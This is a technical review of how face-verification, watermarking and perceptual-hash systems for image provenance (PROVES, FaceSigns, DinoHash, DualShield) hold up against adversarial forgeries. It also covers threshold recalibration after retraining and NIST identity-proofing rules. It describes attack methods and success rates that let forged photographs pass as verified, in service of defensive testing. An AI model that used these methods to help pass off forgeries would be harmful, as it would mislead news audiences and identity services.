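|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 0.10 | 0.90 | outdoors | verified |
| Darkened | 0.35 | 0.65 | none | warning |
| New indoor background | 0.95 | 0.05 | indoors | failed |
| New indoor background with faint noise | 0.15 | 0.85 | outdoors | verified (wrong) |

In the last row, the forger has added noise to bring *q* back down. Xie and colleagues set the same limits on this forger as on one who replaces a face.

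Both white-box and black-box attacks were highly effective against the ordinary classifier, so keeping it secret gave little protection. Adversarial training made it less accurate on harmlessly edited photographs, but Xie and colleagues could then get over 90% of predictions right while fewer than 20% of attacks succeeded.

That is a large improvement, but an operator might still find it inadequate, because nearly one in ten genuine photographs could fail or produce a warning and nearly one in five forgeries could pass. Xie and colleagues don't say whether the 20% refers to white-box or black-box attacks.

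The label describes very little of the background. A forger could move a politician from a street to a beach without any perturbation, because both scenes are outdoors. Signing a more specific label, such as "beach", would catch this forgery, but harmless crops would probably change the classifier's output more often.

### Why training helped more on scenes

Much of the difference existed before training. Black-box attacks almost always failed on faces but succeeded on scenes, so the scene check had much more room to improve.

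False rejections are harder to compare. Training raised them from 0.1% to 7% for faces, but the trained scene check may fail to verify a similar share of genuine photographs. The face result looks worse because the face check started with almost no errors.

Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that a scene forger only has to get a picture anywhere across a single boundary, while a face forger has to bring a long list of numbers close to one particular stored list. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that an attacker can fool a classifier with 1,000 outputs by changing one of them, but has to change at least 500 bits of a 1,000-bit image code. They report that attacks succeeded less often against longer codes, but give no figures.

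This would help explain why black-box attacks on faces failed. But white-box attacks still succeeded, so a long list of numbers is not enough protection by itself.

The scene check also gives a forger more of the picture to perturb, since it covers the whole background rather than only the area inside the face box. Xie and colleagues argue that signing specific content, such as faces, leaves less scope for attack than computing one embedding from the entire image, but they didn't test this separately. If the scene classifier reads 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, it has four times as many pixel values as a 112 by 112 face crop. The attacker's advantage is probably less than fourfold, because each value tends to matter less in a larger picture.

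The drop in accuracy may come from the kind of detail each network needs. Sky, trees and ceilings are large features that stay visible after a change of four levels, so a scene classifier can ignore faint patterns and still recognize the scene. Telling thousands of people apart takes finer detail, and the training may have taught the face network to ignore some of it. This is also an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it on PROVES.

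Adversarial training doesn't always make comparing embeddings less accurate. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. The resulting measure of image similarity was more robust and more accurate than existing measures. The false alarms in PROVES may therefore come from how Xie and colleagues trained the face network, or from the difficulty of recognising faces, rather than from comparing embeddings.

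To separate these explanations, a tester could make the scene network produce an embedding, compare it with a stored one at a strict threshold, and repeat the adversarial training. If false rejections rose sharply, the comparison would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the fine detail in faces would be a better explanation.

### A watermark that breaks when someone changes the face

PROVES keeps a record of a photograph's content and compares each copy with it. *FaceSigns* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) instead hides a 128-bit message in the pixels. An encoder network adds the message as a faint pattern, and a decoder network reads it back. The message should survive ordinary edits but become unreadable if someone swaps the face.

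During training, the system makes two altered versions of each watermarked picture, one with a harmless edit and one with simulated tampering. The part of the loss that concerns the message is

L = |s − s₁| − |s − s₂|,

where *s* is the hidden message, s₁ is what the decoder reads after the harmless edit, and s₂ is what it reads after the tampering. Minimising L makes the first reading accurate and the second one wrong. Other terms in the loss keep the watermark faint.

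The harmless edits include blur, JPEG compression, changes of colour and contrast, resizing, and small shifts and rotations. To simulate tampering, Neekhara and colleagues removed most of the watermark from the eyes, nose and lips. For example, if watermarking raised a pixel value from 100 to 104, keeping a quarter of the watermark gives 101. They did not use real face-swap software because the system might have learned to recognise only those programs.

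They trained three versions to see what each kind of alteration contributed. The table shows the average share of the message's bits that the decoder recovered. Guessing would recover about 50%. SimSwap and FSFT swap faces with neural networks, while FaceSwap uses older computer graphics.

| Training | No edit | JPEG, quality 50 | SimSwap | FSFT | FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 100.0% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 51.4% |
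| Harmless edits only | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 69.0% |
| Harmless edits and tampering | 99.7% | 98.4% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 31.8% |

When training included no alterations, compression destroyed the message. When training included only harmless edits, the message survived most swaps, so the system would have declared many forgeries genuine. The full version separated harmlessly edited images from swapped ones well, with an AU-ROC of 0.996, but the harmless edits tested were only compression and Instagram colour filters, with no substantial cropping.

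FaceSigns may catch some forgeries that PROVES misses. A poor swap that still resembles the original face can pass an identity comparison, but the swap program redraws the eyes and mouth, which should damage the watermark there. PROVES has an advantage with group photographs because it signs positions. FaceSigns watermarks each face box separately, so a forger who exchanged two whole boxes might leave both messages readable.

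The watermark also reduces image quality. Watermarked images have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 36.08 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about four brightness levels. This is similar to the largest change that PROVES allows a forger to make.

Neekhara and colleagues did not test an attack in which a forger perturbs a swapped face until the decoder reads the right message, the counterpart of the main attack on PROVES. They suggest keeping the message secret and returning only "authentic" or "manipulated", but a forger with a copy of the decoder could bypass both restrictions.

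When the watermark was copied from one picture to another, the decoder recovered only 17.6% of the bits, so the copies would fail. But that is far below the 50% expected by chance, which means most bits came out reversed. The copied pattern still carried information about the message, and a tester should check whether a forger could use it.

### Finding the original with a perceptual hash

A perceptual hash is a short code for a picture. It stays nearly the same when someone makes a small edit to the picture, unlike the hashes that cameras sign. A platform can use it to find the original of a copy that has lost its metadata.

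Suppose a network turns a photograph into the numbers 0.8, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.9. Writing 1 for each positive number and 0 for each negative one gives the hash 1010. A slightly cropped copy might produce 0.7, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.8, which gives the hash 1000 and matches the original in three of the four bits.

DinoHash, which Singhi and colleagues developed, works in this way but uses 96 bits. It starts with 768 numbers from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and reduces them to 96 that are as independent as possible. If each bit of two unrelated pictures has a 50% chance of matching, the chance that at least *t* bits match is

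P(X ≥ t), where X follows a binomial distribution with 96 trials and probability 0.5.

If a match requires at least 80% of the bits to agree, or 77 of 96, the chance of a random match is about one in a billion. A search through 10 million registered pictures would then produce a false match about 1% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because photographs of similar scenes don't match at random.

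Singhi and colleagues tested DinoHash against ordinary edits on a million AI-generated pictures. They cropped 20% from each side, leaving 36% of the area, and compressed the result heavily to imitate a screenshot. They then changed the brightness or contrast, or applied a blur or another smoothing filter. DinoHash's average share of matching bits was 12% higher than that of earlier hashes and watermarks.

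A matching hash doesn't show that a picture is genuine. A face swap changes only a small part of a group photograph, so most of the hash may stay the same. Andriushchenko, Li and colleagues (2022) describe two ways to deal with this in *ARIA*. One trains the hash to stop matching when someone changes the picture's meaning. The other lets the altered copy match, then uses a second network to compare it with the original and highlight the changes for viewers, but this gives an attacker two networks to fool.

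### Hardening a perceptual hash

Singhi and colleagues' first attempt to train DinoHash adversarially failed. They trained the network to keep each picture's hash unchanged after an attack, but it learned to give all pictures the same hash. A face network can fail in the same way when it trains only on matching pairs.

They solved the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original network. The new network had to give the attacked picture the hash that the old network gave the clean one:

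L = CE(N(x′), N₀(x)) + 500 · CE(N(x), N₀(x)).

Here *x* is the clean picture, *x′* is the attacked one, N is the new network and N₀ is the old one. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the new bits are from the old ones. The second term, weighted by 500, keeps the hashes of clean pictures close to their original values. The attack could change each pixel value by up to eight levels.

The same method might work for PROVES, though nobody appears to have tried it. A hardened face network that reproduced the old embeddings of harmlessly edited faces should cause fewer false alarms.

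The evidence that the training made DinoHash robust is weak. Singhi and colleagues report a score of 62.0% under attack with a budget of four levels and 64.8% with eight, compared with at most 0.1% for two other methods. They don't define the score. If it is the share of attacked pictures that still match, more than a third no longer do. If it is the share of matching bits, the average attacked picture would fail an 80% threshold.

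A larger budget also shouldn't help the defender, because an attacker who may change eight levels can still choose to change only four. The same paper reports a similar anomaly for a detector of AI-generated pictures, which was right 64.4% of the time on clean pictures and 84.5% under attack. The attacks may have been too weak, or the test conditions may have differed.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested DinoHash independently, along with seven other hashes, on 300 pictures. They required 80% of the bits to match. White-box attacks prevented a match every time. Black-box attacks, which could query the system up to 1,500 times per picture, succeeded in 15.6% of cases. Mild, harmless edits prevented a match in 0.5%.

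The white-box result is important because anyone can download the network, which its developers released as *DINOHash*. But Sun and colleagues allowed much larger changes than DinoHash's training covered. They limited the total length of the perturbation to 40 or more, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread over a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is

255 × 40 / √(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 11.5 levels

per value, compared with a maximum of eight in training. Neither study therefore settles how well DinoHash resists a perturbation of four or eight levels.

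ARIA provides better evidence that adversarial training can work on image codes. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network to give versions of the same picture similar codes and different pictures different codes, while an attack tried to undo both. The method found the right original for 91.6% of manipulated pictures without an attack and 85.1% with one, compared with 80.1% and 0.0% for earlier work. They saved each attacked picture as a JPEG before testing it, so the perturbations had to survive compression.

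### Protecting a hash without retraining it

Sun and colleagues also propose a defence, DualShield, that leaves the network unchanged. Before a picture is published, DualShield changes each pixel value by up to 16 levels to make the picture's hash more stable. To check a copy, it adds random noise to both the copy and the reference about 5,000 times and accepts the match if most of the noisy pairs match.

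The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three budgets, and the share of mild harmless edits that prevented a match.

| Hash | White-box, before | White-box, after | Black-box, before | Black-box, after | Harmless edits, before | Harmless edits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoHash | 100% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 35.2% | 4.4% | 0% | 7.7% |
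| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 73.1% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 23.6% |

The defence made all three hashes more resistant to attacks but worse at recognising ordinary copies. SSCD's recognition worsened the most, mainly after cropping and rotation. Altering images before publication also visibly changed their texture when Sun and colleagues did it for DinoHash, and a news publisher might not accept such changes.

DualShield also offers a mathematical guarantee. No perturbation shorter than

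R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn a match into a non-match, where σ is the strength of the random noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy pairs match, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.1 and all 5,000 pairs matching, R is about 0.3. That covers a one-level change to about 5,800 of the picture's 786,432 values, far less than the attacks in the table use. The guarantee also doesn't cover cropping, rotation or other edits that move the content.

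A useless hash can also have a low attack success rate. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of the hash from *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a network to give provable guarantees. Black-box attacks never defeated either version, but one version matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures at the threshold used in the test. Testers should therefore always report false matches alongside attack results.

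### Signed credentials after an edit

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) sets out the current C2PA standard, version 2.3. C2PA explains that when a newspaper crops a photograph in software that supports the standard, the software adds a manifest that lists the crop and names the original as the parent. Viewers still have to trust the signer, because no step checks whether the faces or the scene still match the original. Singhi and colleagues object that any change to a picture invalidates the signature, but this is a problem mainly when the editing software doesn't add a new manifest. For copies that have lost their metadata, C2PA (2024) describes how a browser could read an invisible watermark and retrieve the credentials from the cloud. According to C2PA, TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, but membership doesn't ensure that credentials survive an upload.

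## Rechecking ordinary edits and resetting the threshold

A threshold chosen for a network may no longer suit it after retraining. Xie and colleagues chose the PROVES threshold of 0.7 from test results to limit false alarms, but don't say whether they repeated this after adversarial training. Part of the rise in false rejections from 0.1% to 7% may therefore come from an outdated threshold.

### How an old threshold misleads

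The scores below are invented to show how one original network and two retrained versions might score five genuine copies and five forgeries. For each network, the last column uses the highest threshold that still accepts all five genuine copies.

| Network | Genuine copies after ordinary edits | Forgeries | Errors at the old threshold, 0.70 | Errors at a reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.35 | accepts 1 forgery | at 0.74, accepts 1 forgery |
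| Retrained A | 0.76, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.43, 0.36, 0.30, 0.22 | refuses 3 genuine copies | at 0.62, none |
| Retrained B | 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.68, 0.65, 0.60, 0.49, 0.40 | refuses 2 genuine copies | at 0.58, accepts 3 forgeries |

Network A separates genuine copies from forgeries perfectly, but it looks useless at a threshold of 0.70 because it rejects most genuine copies. Network B accepts three of the five forgeries once its threshold is low enough for genuine copies to pass, though it seems safer than the original at 0.70 because it accepts none.

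A fair comparison gives each network its own threshold, chosen by the same rule. Arvinte and colleagues did this when they compared their hardened verifier with DOA, the older patch defence. At a 5% false positive rate, DOA caught 19.8% of dodging attacks and their verifier caught 25.2%.

The tester also has to choose the threshold on different pictures from those used to report the results. In the table, each reset threshold equals the lowest of the five genuine scores, so the network accepts every copy used to choose it. A sixth copy of the same kind has a one in six chance of scoring lower than the other five and being refused. The reported false rejection rate would be 0%, but the expected rate on new copies would be about 17%.

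### The procedure after retraining

1. Fix the network, the face detector and the alignment method. A later change to any of them means starting again.
2. Divide the test material into a calibration set and a final set, with no person or photograph in both.
3. Score genuine pictures after ordinary edits, unaltered pictures of different people, face swaps and attacked pictures. Plot the scores of each group separately.
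4. Choose the threshold on the calibration set, using a rule written down beforehand, such as refusing at most 0.1% of genuine faces.
5. Recompute the attacks for the new network and the new threshold.
6. Run the final set at that one threshold and report every error rate.
7. Do the same for the old network, using the same rule.

Step 5 matters because some attacks, such as C&W, stop changing the score once it crosses the threshold. The images they produce therefore tend to score just beyond the old threshold, so a slightly stricter threshold would appear to defeat nearly all of them. An attacker who aimed at the new threshold might succeed just as often as before.

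The results need a separate row for each type of edit. Suppose a test uses equal numbers of five types of edit and finds a false rejection rate of 1%. The rate could be 1% for every type, or 0.1% for four of them and 4.6% for rotation. In the second case, the operator could retrain with more rotated pictures or permit only smaller rotations, instead of lowering the threshold for every edit. Xie and colleagues measured rotation separately but applied their other edits together, so their results don't show which of those caused the failures. A full test applies each edit to both forgeries and genuine copies, first alone at the limit of its permitted range and then in combination with the others.

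In PROVES, the notary also uses the threshold to choose the faces from which it calculates the picture's scale and shift. A lower threshold could let a wrong match into that calculation and cause a false alarm about a different face. The tester therefore has to rerun the whole process, not only the face network.

Retraining also complicates checks on old records, because the new network will usually give a face a different embedding from the one in its signed PROVES record. The notary would have to sign old pictures again from their originals or keep the old network, with its old threshold, to check them. If it kept the old network, a forger could avoid the hardened one by choosing an older photograph.

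Scores can also change without retraining. Arvinte and colleagues averaged the embedding distances for each picture and its mirror image, and chose the most typical photograph of each person as the reference. Together, these changes raised their verifier's AU-ROC against adversarial eyeglasses from 0.773 to 0.868. Operators who make such changes should also recheck the threshold.

### What false rejections cost

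The earlier calculation for a photograph of five people works for any number of faces. If each of *k* faces fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Faces in the photograph | p = 0.1% | p = 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 77% |

The photographs in the PROVES test had about five faces each. For fewer than 1% of such photographs to trigger a false alarm, the false-alarm rate per face has to stay below about 0.2%.

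A strong colour change affects every face in a picture, so the errors may occur together. At 7% per face, 7% of five-person photographs would have a false alarm if all five faces always failed together, and 35% would if no two ever did. The tester should therefore count the photographs with false alarms as well as the faces.

False alarms also make the true ones less useful. Suppose a news site checks 10,000 photographs, each showing five people. Ten are forgeries, and the system catches them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per face, it would also raise about 50 false alarms, so one alarm in six would be real. At 7%, it would raise about 3,040 false alarms, and one alarm in 305 would be real. An editor could check 60 pictures by hand but probably not 3,050.

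### Ignoring small changes and noticing real ones

Resetting the threshold can't repair a network that has learned to ignore changes that matter. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish sensitivity errors, where a small change alters the network's answer even though a person would see the same content, from invariance errors, where a small change alters the content but not the network's answer. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity errors for changes up to the size limit used in training, but it can cause invariance errors.

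The conflict arises because the size of a pixel change doesn't show how the change affects the content. In one of their examples, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They also added invisible random noise to the original, changing it by the same total amount. A network that ignored every change of that size would miss the pineapple, while one that reacted to all of them would react to the noise too.

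Their experiments on handwritten digits show that ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. They compared an ordinary network with one hardened by PGD training with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both agreed with human readers on 99% of unaltered digits. The researchers then altered digits within the same limit until people read a different digit. The ordinary network agreed with the new reading 33% of the time, and the hardened network never did. This second comparison uses few pictures, because only 21 of 100 automatic attempts at this limit changed what people read.

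PGD training with changes of up to 0.2 also made a network more likely than an ordinary one to miss real alterations of 0.3 or more, even though protection against noise doesn't extend much beyond the largest changes used in training.

A change of four or eight brightness levels won't turn Anna into Ben, so training a face network on changes that small doesn't directly teach it to ignore changes of identity. But the digit results suggest it might become less sensitive to larger, real changes. Nobody seems to have tested this on PROVES. A tester could compare how many poor swaps and partial forgeries (with only the eyes or the mouth replaced) the old and new networks accept, each at its own threshold.

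People have to decide which of these pictures count as forgeries. Tramèr and colleagues showed their altered digits to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. A similar rule could work for faces. They also prove that a measure that always ranked pictures by content would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier (for faces, it would already be a perfect verifier), so no pixel measure can replace human judgment here.

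### Training on ordinary edits

A developer can lower false rejections by training on harmlessly edited pictures, a method called data augmentation. Adversarial training also uses altered pictures with their original labels, but the developer chooses the alterations differently.

| | Augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | an edit from the accept list | a perturbation within the budget |
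| How the trainer chooses it | at random | by searching for the one that does most damage |
| What the training reduces | the average loss over many edits | the largest loss the attack can find |
| Extra computation | very little | often several times that of ordinary training |

Suppose four random crops of Anna's photograph produce losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Augmentation trains the network to reduce the average loss, which is 0.2. Adversarial training searches for a perturbation with a high loss and might find one at 2.13, as in the earlier toy example. Random edits would almost never produce that perturbation, so augmentation gives little protection against a computed attack. In PROVES, white-box attacks easily fooled a network trained on recoloured pictures.

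A developer who needs a model to resist attacks and tolerate ordinary edits can apply a random edit to a picture, then compute the perturbation on the edited version. Xie and colleagues mention augmentation for their face network but don't say whether they kept it during adversarial training or added crops and rotations.

Tramèr and colleagues tried a combination of this kind on digits, slightly rotating and shifting each picture before adding noise. These networks missed fewer real alterations than networks trained on noise alone, but with large noise budgets they still did worse than an ordinary network. Training them on both tasks also became harder as the budget grew. If a face verifier's accuracy drops sharply when training combines ordinary edits with perturbations, the budget may therefore be too large.

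### Errors that make a network look safer

Testing only with the attack used in training, or only at the same perturbation budget, overstates the protection. Tramèr and colleagues cite a digit-recognition network that was trained on PGD perturbations of up to 0.3 and had very little protection at 0.4. A tester should raise the budget past the training limit and run other types of attack.

At least one attack should exploit the way the defence works. Arvinte and colleagues had used generated faces in training, so they suspected that an attacker might do better by imitating the generator's version of the victim instead of the real photograph. When they let the attacker use whichever worked better, the AU-ROC fell only from 0.868 to 0.867, which is reassuring because there was a specific reason to think the attack would work.

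The forgeries used in a test can be too weak. *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports a finding by biometrics researcher Stephanie Schuckers that, in most of the benchmark face-swap datasets her laboratory examined, the swaps didn't match the person they were meant to imitate. Rejecting such swaps is little evidence that a verifier can reject convincing ones. For an identity check, the tester should first confirm on other face networks that each swap matches the victim. For image verification, the tester should keep poor swaps in the test, because they may still match the original face.

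Small samples cause a different error, which is to claim more precision than the data allow. By the earlier estimate, which assumes one failed face per picture, the Inception-ResNet version of PROVES gave a false alarm on about 4 of 754 photographs, a rate of *p* = 0.53%. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, runs from the lower to the upper value of

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

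where *n* is 754 and *z* is 1.96. The result is 0.2% to 1.4%. In 10,000 similar photographs, the site could therefore expect anywhere from about 20 to 140 false alarms. A retrained network with eight failures instead of four would not clearly be worse.

As with swaps, the number of people matters as well as the number of pictures. More attacked pictures of Arvinte and colleagues' 27 test subjects would narrow the calculated interval but would not show how the verifier treats new people.

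### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set minimum results for services that check who a new customer is. The guidelines' volume on logging in has separate rules for returning customers.

| | Checking a new customer | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 in every demographic group |
| Genuine pairs refused | at most 1 in 100 | below 5% recommended |
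| Demographic differences | no group more than 25% worse than the whole population | covered by the false-match limit |
| Threshold | one fixed value for everybody | one fixed value for everybody |
| Presentation attacks accepted, such as masks and replayed videos | below 7% for remote checks | detection required for faces, below 7% recommended |
| Injected media, which bypass the camera | controls and tests required, but no maximum error rate | checks on the camera and device recommended |

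After retraining, an operator may reset the threshold but can't set a separate one for each demographic group. Independent organisations must periodically test the algorithms of services that check new customers, and NIST recommends that these services also run internal tests in line with the supplier's updates. The services must publish their test results, at least in summary.

These limits require large tests. By the rule of three used earlier for swaps, showing a false match rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent comparisons without an error. Pairing 246 people with one another gives 30,135 comparisons, but they aren't independent because each person appears in 245 of them. The demographic limit is even harder to check. If the overall rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, a group may reach 1.25 in 10,000. Measuring the group's rate with a margin of error no larger than that difference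 takes

1.96² × 0.000125 / 0.000025² ≈ 768,000

independent comparisons for that group alone.

Biometrics Security iTC, a group that writes guidance on testing biometric products, noticed the gap in the draft. In its *Comment Template for: NIST SP 800-63-4 Suite*, it proposed that systems should meet the false-match limit "with adequate confidence level". The final rule for logging in doesn't contain that phrase, but it requires tests that follow the international standard for biometric performance.

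A verifier could also meet the false-match limit for logging in and still accept most face swaps, because the limit applies to strangers who make no effort to look like the victim. NIST warns that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

A maximum acceptance rate of 7% for presentation attacks also leaves some risk. The login rules allow ten failed attempts in a row before imposing a delay if the system detects presentation attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in within ten attempts about 52% of the time. But the overall limit of 100 consecutive failures rules out query attacks that need thousands of attempts on one account.

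Dodging, or altering a photograph to avoid being recognised, gets less attention. A service may search its existing customers to check whether a new applicant has already enrolled under another name. NIST allows at most 1 in 1,000 of these searches to wrongly report a match, but the same rules set no limit on missed duplicates. An applicant with an altered photograph could therefore pass the search without affecting any of the required error rates.

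Attackers usually inject swapped or perturbed media into a remote identity check rather than show it to a camera, because the camera may not capture faint pixel changes. Services that check new customers must look for signs of a false camera and examine all submitted media for manipulation. They must also test their automatic detectors on available fakes and record which kinds they used and how many the detectors missed. But each service chooses its own fakes, and no result counts as a failure.

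Laboratories generally follow CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for testing injection attack detection (IAD), while an international standard is in development, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* describes one certification in which the laboratory injected deepfakes and artificially generated videos into a company's product. Such a test measures whether the system detects the injection, not how often the face network would accept a perturbed picture that got through.

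NIST's biometric requirements don't include that measurement either. They set no perturbation budget and no maximum success rate for white-box or transferred attacks. NIST does recommend that services periodically have independent testers attack their fraud controls. An operator could ask those testers to include perturbed faces and to report the results at the same threshold as the official error rates.
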